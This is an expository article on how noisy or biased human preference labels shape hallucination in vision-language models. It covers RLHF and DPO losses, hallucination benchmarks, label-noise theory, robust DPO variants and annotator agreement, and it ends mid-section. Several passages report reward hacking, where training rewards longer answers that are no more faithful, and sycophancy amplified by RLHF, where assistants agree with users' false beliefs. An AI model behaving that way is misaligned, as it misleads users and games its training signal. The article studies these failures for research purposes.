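# How the quality of human preference labels affects alignment and hallucination in vision-language models

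## Preference labels, hallucination and how each is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Assistants built on such models can describe a photograph or read a chart, but they are known to hallucinate, meaning that their answers include content the image does not support, such as an absent object or a wrong colour, number or position. A common remedy is to tune the assistant on thousands of preference labels. To produce each label, a person, or sometimes another model, compares two answers to the same question about the same image and records which is better. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026), a survey of current methods, lists reducing hallucination among the central goals of such data. How well the remedy works depends partly on the labels, which can be biased, carelessly chosen or given without regard to what the image shows.

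### One pair and its label

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) includes a photograph of a woman on the phone with captions from two systems. One system produced "A woman is talking on a cell phone." The other produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," but there is no bench in the photograph. The longer caption is more specific and reads well, and it scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure that compares a caption's wording with captions people have written. The accurate caption scored 0.54.

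If an annotator has to mark one of the two captions as chosen and the other as rejected, the choice depends heavily on the instructions. In *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) trained LLaVA-RLHF, an early preference-tuned VLM. They asked crowdworkers first which response had fewer hallucinations and then, if the two tied, which was more helpful or less incorrect. Under that rule, the short caption wins if the annotator notices that the bench is missing from the image. An annotator asked only for "the better caption" might well choose the one that mentions the bench.

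The training data records only which answer the annotator preferred, without the reason for the choice or the annotator's confidence. Two worked examples from the instructions that Sun and colleagues gave their crowdworkers show the errors this can hide. In one, two descriptions of a crowded street both contain errors, and the preferred one mentions a man holding an umbrella, although nobody in the picture holds one. The label may still be correct as a comparison, but it marks an answer with an invented umbrella as the better one. In the other, about a sleeping cat, the label favours Response 1 as having fewer hallucinations. According to the explanation beneath it, Response 1 misplaces the cat's paws and Response 2 is accurate, so the label is backwards.

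Other projects collect more than a choice of the better answer. In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had annotators score helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethical considerations separately, then rank the answers and write down their reasons. The evaluation guidelines in *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions* (2026) direct annotators, who also have captions and object locations, to the exact segment that conflicts with the image. In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) had people rewrite the wrong segments, so that the original and corrected text form the pair (a segment-level correction). The corrected answers averaged 64.4 words and 2.65 corrected segments. An ordinary label comparing two uncorrected answers of that kind would record one choice for about five errors.

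### How a label enters training

*A Survey on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical VLM as an image encoder, which turns the picture into numerical features, joined to a language model by a small connector, which converts those features into a form the language model can process. In Qwen-VL, the language model has 7.7 billion parameters, the encoder 1.9 billion and the connector about 0.08 billion. *Aligning Multimodal LLM with Human Preference* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) divides training into three phases: pre-training on image-caption pairs, instruction tuning on example dialogues, and alignment with human preference. Preference labels are used in the third phase, in one of two ways.

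The older route starts with a reward model, usually a copy of the tuned VLM whose output layer now produces one number, a score for an answer. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical account of paired comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers one answer depends only on the difference between the two scores. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(I,x,y_w) - r_\theta(I,x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

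Here $I$ is the image, $x$ the question, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. $D$ is the set of labelled pairs, $\mathbb{E}$ the average over them, $r_\theta$ the score from a reward model with parameters $\theta$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If both answers get the same score, the predicted probability of the label is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 88% and the loss is 0.13. The formula uses only differences between scores, so a high score means an answer is likely to be chosen over others but doesn't guarantee that the answer is accurate.

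Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its own answers score well:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(I,x),\,y\sim\pi_\phi}\big[r_\theta(I,x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\phi(y|I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}}(y|I,x)\big)$$

The assistant is $\pi_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi(y|I,x)$ is the probability it gives to answer $y$. $\pi_{\text{init}}$ is the same assistant before this phase. $\mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two differ, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty is used because the reward model only approximates human judgement, and training can exploit its weaknesses, a failure known as reward hacking. Sun and colleagues saw this in an ablation, where ordinary reinforcement learning raised the score on LLaVA-Bench, a general test of answer quality, from 86.3 to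 93.4, but left the score on their hallucination test at 1.8 out of 6. They attribute this to longer answers, which the reward model scored higher even though they were no more faithful to the image.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without the separate reward model. As Yu and colleagues explain in the RLHF-V paper, the objective above has a best possible assistant $\pi_*$, and one can write the reward in terms of it:

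$$r(I,x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_*(y|I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|I,x)} + \beta \log Z(I,x)$$

The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the assistant from before training, and $Z$ is a normalising term that depends on the image and question but not on the answer. Both answers in a pair share an image and a question, so $Z$ cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry loss. With the assistant under training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi_*$, what remains is

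$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(I,x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|I,x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|I,x)}\right)\right]$$

In this formula, $\theta$ is the assistant's parameters. Each logarithm measures how much more likely an answer has become since training began, and the loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. An answer's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). The loss treats all tokens alike, so training reinforces the invented umbrella as much as the accurate sentences around it. In both losses, the label appears only as the subscripts $w$ and $l$, so a mistaken label swaps them and training favours the answer with the bench.

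### Ways a label can be poor

Some labeling errors are accidents, such as when an annotator misreads which answer is A or clicks the wrong button. When these mistakes don't depend on what the answers contain, they are random label noise. The cat example could be random noise, but we can't tell from a single case.

A missed visual error is different because the annotator meant the label but did not see the problem. Hallucinations tend to be plausible. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) found that roughly half of the objects invented by four early VLMs were among the ten most frequent objects in the image collection. An invented bench in a park scene is presumably easier to overlook than an invented giraffe, so annotators' misses are probably concentrated among the errors the model makes most often.

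Annotators may also reward length or style. This causes systematic label bias, meaning errors that lean in one direction, which a model can learn. The clearest numbers come from AI feedback (labels produced by a model). *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines VLFeedback, a widely used dataset rated by GPT-4V, and keeps only pairs whose answers differ by at most 15% in word count. The preferred answers still contained 1.48 times as many hedging expressions; forms of "appears to be" occurred 381 times in preferred answers and 206 times in rejected ones. Hedging is sometimes appropriate, such as when a picture is blurry, so the count alone does not prove a defect. However, the paper also reports that model judges can favour wordier, more hedged answers when the visual content is held fixed, which is stronger evidence of bias.

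Yu and colleagues separate these influences by writing the difference between a preferred and an inferior answer as $Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$. Here $Y_p$ is the behaviour people truly prefer, $Y_s$ is a shallow feature that correlates with it in the data, such as certain favourite words, and $Y_n$ is the ordinary variation between two ways of saying the same thing. $Y_n$ differs from label noise because it is present even when every label is right. It makes $Y_p$ harder to pick out, so training needs more pairs.

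Long answers about a detailed image usually have different merits and flaws, and Yu and colleagues report that annotators often cannot agree on which is better overall. If they must pick one anyway, the label is close to random. Zhang and colleagues resolved ties by having annotators change the answers. When all the answers were equally bad, annotators wrote a correct one, and when all were equally good, they added errors to one. This gives a clear label, but the pairs then contain text that no model produced.

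Finally, annotators may use different standards. Rohrbach and colleagues cite a movie-description contest whose human judges cared more about correctness than specificity, and a study of visually impaired users who disagreed on whether they wanted coverage or correctness. Two careful people can disagree about the bench caption even though both see there is no bench. Such cases lower annotator agreement (how often annotators give the same label), and checking the picture more carefully would not raise it.

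### What the hallucination measures count

*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) notes that no measure of faithfulness has become standard and that researchers usually report several. The measures give different results often enough that it matters which one a study used.

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced, checks the objects in a caption against the objects known to be in the image:

$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

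The bench caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so its $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.33 and its $\text{CHAIR}_s$ is 1. The list of true objects comes from COCO, a collection of human-annotated everyday photographs, and covers 80 kinds of object. CHAIR does not penalise a wrong colour, count or position, or an invented object outside those 80 kinds. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) points out that CHAIR also ignores whether a caption mentions the objects that are really there, and so reports F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) beside it.

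This makes CHAIR very sensitive to length. Li and colleagues compared two nearly identical prompts, one asking for "a short caption" and the other for "a brief description". LLaVA's captions averaged 64 words with the first prompt and 91 with the second, and its $\text{CHAIR}_s$ rose from 32.7% to 62.7%. Preference training that only shortens an assistant's responses can therefore appear to reduce hallucination.

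Object HalBench applies the same two rates to detailed descriptions of COCO images. Yu and colleagues used eight prompts to make the results more stable. Recent work such as *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) runs the benchmark on 300 instances. It shares CHAIR's limitations, but because the prompts ask for detail, a model is less able to score well by saying little.

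POPE, from Li and colleagues, replaces free description with questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions ask about objects that are in the image. The absent objects for the other half are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside what is in the image. The full version described in *Efficient Contrastive Decoding with Probabilistic Hallucination Detection* (2025) has 27,000 questions over three datasets. Scoring is simple and caption length no longer affects the result, but a model can score well and still invent objects when it writes a paragraph. POPE has also lost most of its power to distinguish between models. *RePOPE* (2025) finds that many models score above 90% on both present and absent objects, even after errors in POPE's labels are corrected, and *DASH* (2025) also describes the benchmark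 as saturated.

AMBER, by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, has 1,004 images with fresh annotations and two parts. In the first, the model describes each image, and software extracts the nouns and drops any that are not on AMBER's object list. Besides CHAIR, the result includes Hal, the share of descriptions with at least one invented object; Cog, the share of mentioned objects that annotators had listed in advance as likely inventions for that image; and a coverage score:

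$$\text{Cover} = \frac{\text{real objects mentioned}}{\text{all annotated objects in the image}}$$

Coverage measures how much of a scene a model describes, which CHAIR does not. In the original results, GPT-4V had a lower CHAIR than Qwen-VL (4.6% against 5.5%), but more of its descriptions contained an invented object (30.7% against 23.6%), so neither model is simply more faithful. GPT-4V may have had more descriptions with invented objects because it mentioned far more of each scene (67.1% coverage against 49.4%) and so had more chances to make a mistake.

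AMBER's CHAIR scores are also not directly comparable with COCO's. According to *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025), AMBER averages the score over images, while the COCO version pools all object mentions. If one caption mentions two objects, one of them invented, and another mentions eight, none invented, pooling gives 10% and averaging gives 25%.

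The second part of AMBER has yes-or-no questions about existence, attributes and relations, and its F1 score treats "no" as the positive class. Models that almost always answer "yes" therefore score lower than on POPE, where always answering "yes" gives an F1 of about 67%. On POPE, mPLUG-Owl answered "yes" 97.6% of the time and got an F1 of 67.2%, but its F1 on AMBER's existence questions was 17.2%.

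MMHal-Bench, from Sun and colleagues, is the only one of these measures that grades open-ended answers as a whole. Its 96 questions cover eight types, including counting, comparison, spatial relations and objects that are not in the image, and all were chosen because an early LLaVA model got them wrong. GPT-4 rates each answer from 0 to 6 without seeing the image, using a list of object names and a human-written answer. Scores below 3 count as hallucinated. An accurate but uninformative answer earns a 3, while a very informative answer with a false claim earns a 2. Sun and colleagues concede that short or evasive answers can score well.

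They also reported 94% agreement between GPT-4 and human judges on the answers of two models. Yu and colleagues later found GPT-4 unreliable at spotting hallucinations on this test, because the written annotations were incomplete, and used human judges instead. The average score and the hallucination rate do not always change together. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, answers became more informative after preference training and the average score rose from 3.22 to 4.08, but the hallucination rate stayed at 38.54%. The test has 96 questions, so a single answer changes the hallucination rate by about one percentage point.

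### What reward-model benchmarks measure

Benchmarks for reward models consist of pairs of answers with preference labels that the benchmark's makers treat as correct. The reward model scores both answers in each pair, and its accuracy is the share of pairs in which the answer the label prefers scores higher, so random guessing gives about 50%.

*VL-RewardBench* (2024) covers general questions, hallucination and reasoning. *BaseReward* (2025) distinguishes two figures that papers quote for this benchmark, overall accuracy across all pairs and macro-average accuracy, which is the mean over categories. The two can differ by several points. *Learning What Matters* (2026) lists the open model Skywork-VL-Reward at 79.84% on hallucination, 65.75% on general questions and 60.88% on reasoning, with an overall accuracy of 72.98% and a macro average of 68.82%. Together, these figures imply that hallucination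 pairs make up more than half of the benchmark.

*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) is broader, with 5,211 expert-labelled pairs covering general correctness, preference, knowledge, reasoning, safety and visual question answering. When it launched in early 2025, the best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72%.

MM-RLHF-RewardBench is much smaller, with 170 pairs that Zhang and colleagues drew from their own dataset. Each question comes with several ranked answers. ACC is the share of pairs that the reward model orders correctly, and ACC+ is the share of questions for which it orders every pair correctly. A question with four ranked answers yields six pairs, so a model that gets only the closest pair wrong scores 83% on ACC for that question and zero on ACC+.

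A high score on any of these benchmarks means that a reward model's choices match those of one group of annotators on one mix of tasks. Zhang and colleagues report that their reward model clearly beat GPT-4o on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, yet *Learning What Matters* lists the same model at 50.15% overall on VL-RewardBench, no better than guessing. The benchmarks also use a fixed set of answers, while the assistant keeps producing new ones during reinforcement learning. The long answers that Sun and colleagues' reward model scored too highly appeared only during this training.

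## What theory predicts when labels are wrong

Both training losses treat every preference label as correct. The damage from wrong labels depends partly on how many there are, but more on whether the errors follow a pattern. Most of the theory concerns text-only assistants or binary classification, but the mathematics is the same when the input also includes an image.

### Random flips

Suppose a careful annotator would prefer the accurate phone caption to the one with the invented bench with probability $p$, and that a slip, such as a click on the wrong button, then reverses the label with probability $e$, whatever the captions contain. The recorded label favours the accurate caption if the annotator preferred it and didn't slip, or preferred the other one and did:

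$$\tilde p = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

With $p = 0.9$ and $e = 0.2$, the observed probability is 0.74. In the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between two scores is the log-odds, $\ln[p/(1-p)]$, so the reward gap that best fits the labels shrinks from about 2.20 to 1.05. It is still positive, and with enough labels the reward model still scores the accurate caption higher. Rearranging the formula shows that this holds generally:

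$$\tilde p - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

As long as fewer than half the labels flip, the preference stays on the right side of one half.

At this flip rate, the reward gap shrinks most for the clearest preferences. A weak preference of $p = 0.6$ loses about 40% of its gap (from 0.41 to 0.24), and a near-certain one of $p = 0.99$ loses about 70% (from 4.60 to 1.35). No preference can produce a gap above 1.39, because at least a fifth of the labels will point the other way. A reward model trained on such labels therefore understates how much worse an obviously invented detail is than a debatable word choice. In DPO, a smaller gap also leaves the model closer to its starting point, the reference model. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports slower movement away from the reference model when 10% and 30% of the labels were swapped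 in a text experiment.

More labels can compensate for flipped ones. The random error in the share of labels that favour the accurate caption shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of labels. A flip rate of $e$ multiplies that share's margin above one half by $1-2e$, so keeping the margin equally large relative to the error takes roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels. That is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

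*Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) derives the same factor for a version of DPO that corrects for flipped labels. The proof covers models whose log-probabilities are linear in a fixed set of features, and it requires the starting model's answers to vary along all of those features. It also relies on errors averaging out across similar pairs. A large network that sees each pair with only one label may instead memorise the wrong labels.

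### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

A developer who knows the flip rate can undo the shrinkage. Write $\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l)$ for the ordinary DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)$ for the loss on the same pair with the label reversed. The robust DPO loss of Chowdhury and colleagues is

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_e = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w,y_l) - e\,\mathcal{L}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

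To see that it is unbiased, let $A$ be the ordinary loss under the true label and $B$ the loss under the reversed one. The recorded label is right with probability $1-e$ and reversed with probability $e$, so the average is

$$(1-e)\,\frac{(1-e)A - eB}{1-2e} + e\,\frac{(1-e)B - eA}{1-2e} = \frac{(1-e)^2 - e^2}{1-2e}\,A = A$$

The two terms in $B$ cancel, and $(1-e)^2 - e^2$ equals $1-2e$. The corrected loss, averaged over the flips, therefore equals the loss with clean labels.

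On a single pair, the corrected loss can be negative, and it varies more than the ordinary loss. Take $e = 0.2$ and an assistant whose scores currently give the truly preferred answer a 90% chance of winning, so that $A = 0.105$ and $B = 2.303$. The corrected loss is $-0.63$ if the recorded label is right and 3.03 if it is wrong. Weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, these average 0.105, which equals $A$. The ordinary loss would be 0.11 or 2.30. The correction therefore increases the spread by a factor of $1/(1-2e)$, or 1.67, and the variance by its square, 2.78, which is also the factor by which the required data grows.

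The corrected loss can go below zero, and on a correctly labeled pair it keeps falling without limit as the assistant becomes more certain, whereas the ordinary loss levels off at zero. The correction adds a constant $e/(1-2e)$, here 0.33, to every pair's weight in the gradient. When the assistant is 90% certain of the better response, a correctly labeled pair has a weight of 0.43 instead of 0.10, and a pair with a flipped label pushes the assistant the wrong way with a weight of 1.23 instead of 0.90. Correct labels outweigh flipped ones on average, but in a small dataset there may be little to offset any one flipped label.

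The derivation assumes that the developer knows $e$ and that $e$ is the same for every pair. Chowdhury and colleagues propose choosing it by cross-validation, which means trying several values on held-out data, though held-out labels usually contain the same kinds of error. If the developer guesses $e'$, the corrected loss turns the observed 0.74 into an estimated preference of $(0.74 - e')/(1-2e')$. The true rate of 0.2 recovers the correct preference of 0.9. A guess of 0.1 undercorrects, giving 0.8, and a guess of 0.25 overcorrects, giving 0.98. A guess of 0.3 gives 1.1, which is not a valid probability, so the loss has no minimum and training keeps widening the gap.

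Other losses avoid these problems but have their own. An earlier "conservative" loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues credit to Mitchell, adds the two terms instead of subtracting one from the other. This keeps the assistant from becoming too certain, but it shrinks the preference a second time, from 0.74 to 0.64 in the running example. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) derives the assistant that clean labels would produce from the one that noisy labels would produce, but its method still has a parameter to adjust.

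Wu and colleagues use a loss that doesn't require estimating a flip rate. It gives more weight to pairs whose labels the assistant already assigns a high probability. At one setting, a label with a predicted probability of 90% gets nine times the weight of one with 10%. This reduces the influence of flipped labels once the assistant is mostly right, but it would equally reduce the influence of a correct label that contradicts a recurring error, such as mentioning a bench in every description of a park.

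### When annotators miss the invented object

Now consider an annotator who never clicks the wrong button but sometimes fails to see that the picture has no bench. Let $d$ be the probability of noticing. An annotator who notices chooses the accurate caption. One who doesn't notice prefers the longer caption, with the bench, with probability $q$. The accurate caption then wins with probability

$$d + (1-d)(1-q)$$

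The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from a study of annotators. With $q = 0.8$, the accurate caption gets 52% of the labels if annotators notice the invention 40% of the time ($d = 0.4$), and 44% if they notice it 30% of the time. Each caption gets half the labels at $d = 0.375$.

Collecting more labels slowly makes a majority for the accurate caption more likely if each label has a 52% chance of favouring it, but less likely if the chance is 44%. At 44%, a majority of 101 independent labels would favour the accurate caption about 11% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 less than 0.01% of the time. Asking several people about each pair doesn't help either. With three independent annotators, the accurate caption wins the vote if at least two choose it, which has a probability of $3 \times 0.44^2 \times 0.56 + 0.44^3$, or about 0.41, compared with 0.44 for a single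 annotator.

This happens only when annotators both miss the error and prefer longer captions. If annotators who miss the error choose at random ($q = 0.5$), the accurate caption still wins 65% of the time at $d = 0.3$. Their misses then act like random label flips at a rate of 35%, which more data can overcome.

The average of $d$ can hide which inventions the labels reinforce. Suppose annotators notice 60% of the inventions in half of the images, where the invented object is obviously out of place, and none in the other half, where it is plausible. The average is still 0.3 and the accurate caption still wins 44% of the labels overall, but it wins 68% in the first half and 20% in the second. A majority vote of three raises the 68% to 76% and lowers the 20% to 10%. Training on those votes would discourage obvious inventions and reinforce plausible ones.

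The value of $d$ can also change during a project. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists fatigue and interface design among the factors that change people's judgements, and *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that such shifts can enter the learned reward if they are systematic. In this example, a tired annotator who drops from 40% to 30% would go from slightly helpful to slightly harmful.

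A small bias in the labels can become a large one in the assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study assistants that agree with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited labels, so there is no sampling error. If the labels fit the Bradley-Terry model, the learned reward is higher on average for agreement than for correction exactly when annotators' average log-odds of preferring agreement are above zero. Even mild optimization of that reward then makes agreement more common. When they tested public reward models on prompts containing a false belief, agreeing answers scored higher on average than correcting ones on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

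The algebra applies to any trait that an answer either has or lacks, including an invented object. If accurate answers win 44% of comparisons against answers with an invented object, the answers with inventions have a reward advantage of 0.24, and the ideal solution of the reinforcement-learning objective multiplies their odds by $e^{0.24/\beta}$. Under the simplifying assumption that reward depends only on whether an answer contains an invention, an assistant that invents something in 20% of its answers before training would do so in about 74% afterward with $\beta = 0.1$. If accurate answers won 52% of comparisons, the share would fall to about 10%. Actual training only approximates the ideal solution, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

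Robust DPO makes this case worse because it magnifies the majority preference in the labels, which here is for the bench. If a developer assumes a random flip rate of 20%, the correction turns the observed 44% into 40%.

### True preference, shallow bias and wording

The split that Yu and colleagues propose in the RLHF-V paper explains part of this. They write $Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$, where $Y_p$ is the true preference, $Y_s$ is shallow features and $Y_n$ is differences in wording. Differences in wording average out over many pairs, as random flips do. Shallow features differ in the same direction across pairs, so adding data with the same correlation doesn't stop a model from learning them in place of the true preference. Yu and colleagues argue for segment-level corrections on the same grounds. The original and corrected answers share most of their text, so they hardly differ in wording or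 style, and most of the remaining difference is $Y_p$.

But the split describes only the two answers, not the annotator, so it has no term for a flipped label. Missed errors are also hard to classify. Yu and colleagues define $Y_s$ as unrelated to human judgement, yet the annotators in the bench example do like the longer caption. Their taste for length belongs to $Y_p$ if "truly preferred" means preferred at a glance, and to $Y_s$ if it means preferred after checking the picture.

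Corrections limit the harm from a missed error because text that appears in both answers largely cancels in the DPO loss. If an annotator rewrites a caption but overlooks an error about a bench, the error stays in both versions. The model then learns almost nothing about the bench from that pair, whereas it might have learned the wrong thing from a ranking. Corrections can still carry a shallow bias. The easiest way to correct the bench error is to delete the phrase that contains it, and if most corrections delete something, the chosen text will usually be the shorter one. A later section covers the RLHF-V experiments, which bear on how much this matters.

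### Flip rates that depend on the pair

In practice, some items are mislabeled more often than others. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (Im and Grigas, 2023) gives the example of a blurred image, which people are more likely to mislabel than a sharp one. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves that the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best for the clean ones if every item's flip rate is below one half and does not depend on which label is true. However, a learner's excess error on clean labels can be up to $1/(1-2\rho_{\max})$ times its excess error on noisy ones, where $\rho_{\max}$ is the highest flip rate of any item. A single kind of item with a 45% flip rate therefore raises the limit to ten times.

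A preference for longer answers breaks the second condition and can break the first. When the earlier annotators, with $d = 0.3$ and $q = 0.8$, compare a long answer with a short one, 56% of their labels are wrong if the short answer is the accurate one, compared with 14% if the long one is. If the two cases are equally common, 65% of all labels are right. The dataset would then look noisy but usable in a check of overall accuracy, even though most labels are wrong where length and accuracy conflict.

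Im and Grigas bound the excess error when labeling mistakes depend on both the item and its true label. Their bound is the sum of a term that shrinks as the dataset grows and a term proportional to the noise rate, which does not shrink with more data. They also show that, in general, no method can remove this remaining error without some clean labels or strong assumptions about how the mistakes arise.

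Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, choose to make assumptions. Their method, FA-DPO, gives each labelled pair its own flip probability $\varepsilon$ and uses the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\big((1-\varepsilon)\,p_\theta + \varepsilon\,(1-p_\theta)\big)\big]$$

Here $p_\theta$ is the probability of the recorded label under the assistant's implicit rewards. A logistic regression predicts $\varepsilon$ from the answers' lengths, their perplexity (a measure of how low a probability the assistant assigns to the text) and the margin between their implicit rewards. Training alternates between this regression and the assistant. A pair with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ has no effect on the assistant, and above 0.5 the gradient reverses, so the assistant learns the opposite of the label. Unlike robust DPO's loss, this loss cannot go negative, and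 at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ it stays between 0.22 and 1.61.

The guarantees for FA-DPO are partly circular. Xu and colleagues prove that it recovers the clean-label solution if the flip probabilities are accurate, and that the flip model converges quickly if the assistant's preferences are already accurate. Both conditions may fail at the start of training, and the labels alone can't separate true preferences from flips. For example, an observed win rate of 44% fits a true preference of 44% with no flips just as well as a true preference of 90% with a flip rate of 57.5%.

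The choice of features is a further limit, because they include the average length and the absolute difference in length, which stay the same if the two answers swap places. The flip model can therefore learn that labels are unreliable when lengths differ, but it can't represent a bias towards the longer answer. In the example above, it would estimate a flip rate of about 35% for both kinds of pair, and the correction would lower the 44% to 30%. The experiments don't test this weakness, because the simulated flips came from a logistic rule on features of the same kind. The method is for text, so none of the features involves an image.

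*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) estimates a reliability weight for every comparison, from 0 for a flipped label to 1 for a correct one. In a simplified linear model, the paper proves that this method can identify flipped labels even if their share stays constant as the dataset grows, except where the two answers are closely matched. The proof assumes that the first fit already points in the right direction, which could easily be false when labels favour invented objects 56% of the time.

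### Disagreement without error

All these corrections assume that each pair has one right label, but sometimes it doesn't. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too verbose. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a full description of a photograph even if it includes a small invention, and 40% prefer a shorter, accurate one. Every label is right for the person who gave it. If a developer treats the 40% as labeling errors and runs robust DPO with a flip rate of 0.4, the estimated preference for the full description becomes $(0.6-0.4)/(1-0.8) = 1$, as if every annotator preferred it.

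Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. They prove that, with unlimited comparisons between random pairs, the usual reward-model loss ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Flipping every label with the same probability $e < 1/2$ does not change this ranking, because it turns each count $B$ into $(1-2e)B + e$. Differences in annotators' values can have stranger effects.

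If developers add a vague but accurate description to the two above, the 60% rank the full description first, the short accurate one second and the vague one last. The 40% rank the short accurate one first, the vague one second and the full one last because of its invention. The full description beats each rival 60% of the time. The short accurate one beats the full description only 40% of the time but always beats the vague one, for an average of 70%, so it gets the highest reward even though most annotators prefer the full description to it. Without the vague answer in the dataset, the full description would come first. The same annotators with the same values can therefore train opposite preferences, depending on which answers the developers collected.

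Comparisons also don't record how much each person cares. The 60% might consider the invention a trivial flaw, while some of the 40% might consider it a serious hazard because they cannot see the picture and may be relying on the description. The labels would be the same if everyone cared equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone. The ranking can be recovered if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer, but that is unlikely when people disagree specifically about invented details.

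One proposed remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. In one version tested on text data, differences between the answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores when annotators judged only helpfulness, 77% when they judged only harmlessness, and 53% when the two sets of labels were mixed. A low figure may mean that the labels combine different standards, but careless annotators would lower it too. Distinguishing these causes requires information that a preference label alone doesn't provide, such as repeated judgements from the same person or separate scores for accuracy and helpfulness.

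## How reliably people judge answers about images

The theoretical examples used made-up rates for how often annotators make accidental mistakes or overlook an object. The real rates are hard to measure because researchers rarely know the right label for every item. Most studies instead have several people label the same items and report how often their labels match.

### What agreement statistics correct for

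Two annotators who never look at the image will still agree some of the time. If nearly all the answers are accurate and both annotators expect that, they will agree most of the time. Most statistics therefore remove the agreement expected by chance:

$$\text{corrected agreement} = \frac{A_o - A_e}{1 - A_e}$$

Here $A_o$ is the share of items on which the labels match, and $A_e$ is the share that would match by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

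Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison. In *FFE-Hallu* (2026), a text-only study of Persian idioms and proverbs, two native speakers marked model answers as correct, incorrect or hallucinated. They agreed on 94.0% of the answers from Qwen3-235B and 91.5% of those from GPT-4.1, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.84 for GPT-4.1. By the formula for kappa, chance alone would produce about 86% agreement on the Qwen answers and 47% on the GPT-4.1 answers, presumably because most of the Qwen answers got the same label.

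Agreement statistics differ mainly in how they estimate chance agreement, $A_e$. Cohen's kappa uses the label frequencies of each of two annotators. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha pool the frequencies across annotators and work for more than two. All three can be low when one label is very common, even if raw agreement is high. Free-marginal alpha avoids this by treating every label as equally likely, so chance agreement on a yes-or-no question is always 50%. Gwet's AC1 uses a formula in which $A_e$ falls as one label becomes more common. A value of 0.7 can therefore reflect different levels of raw agreement in papers that use different statistics.

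### Whether an answer hallucinates

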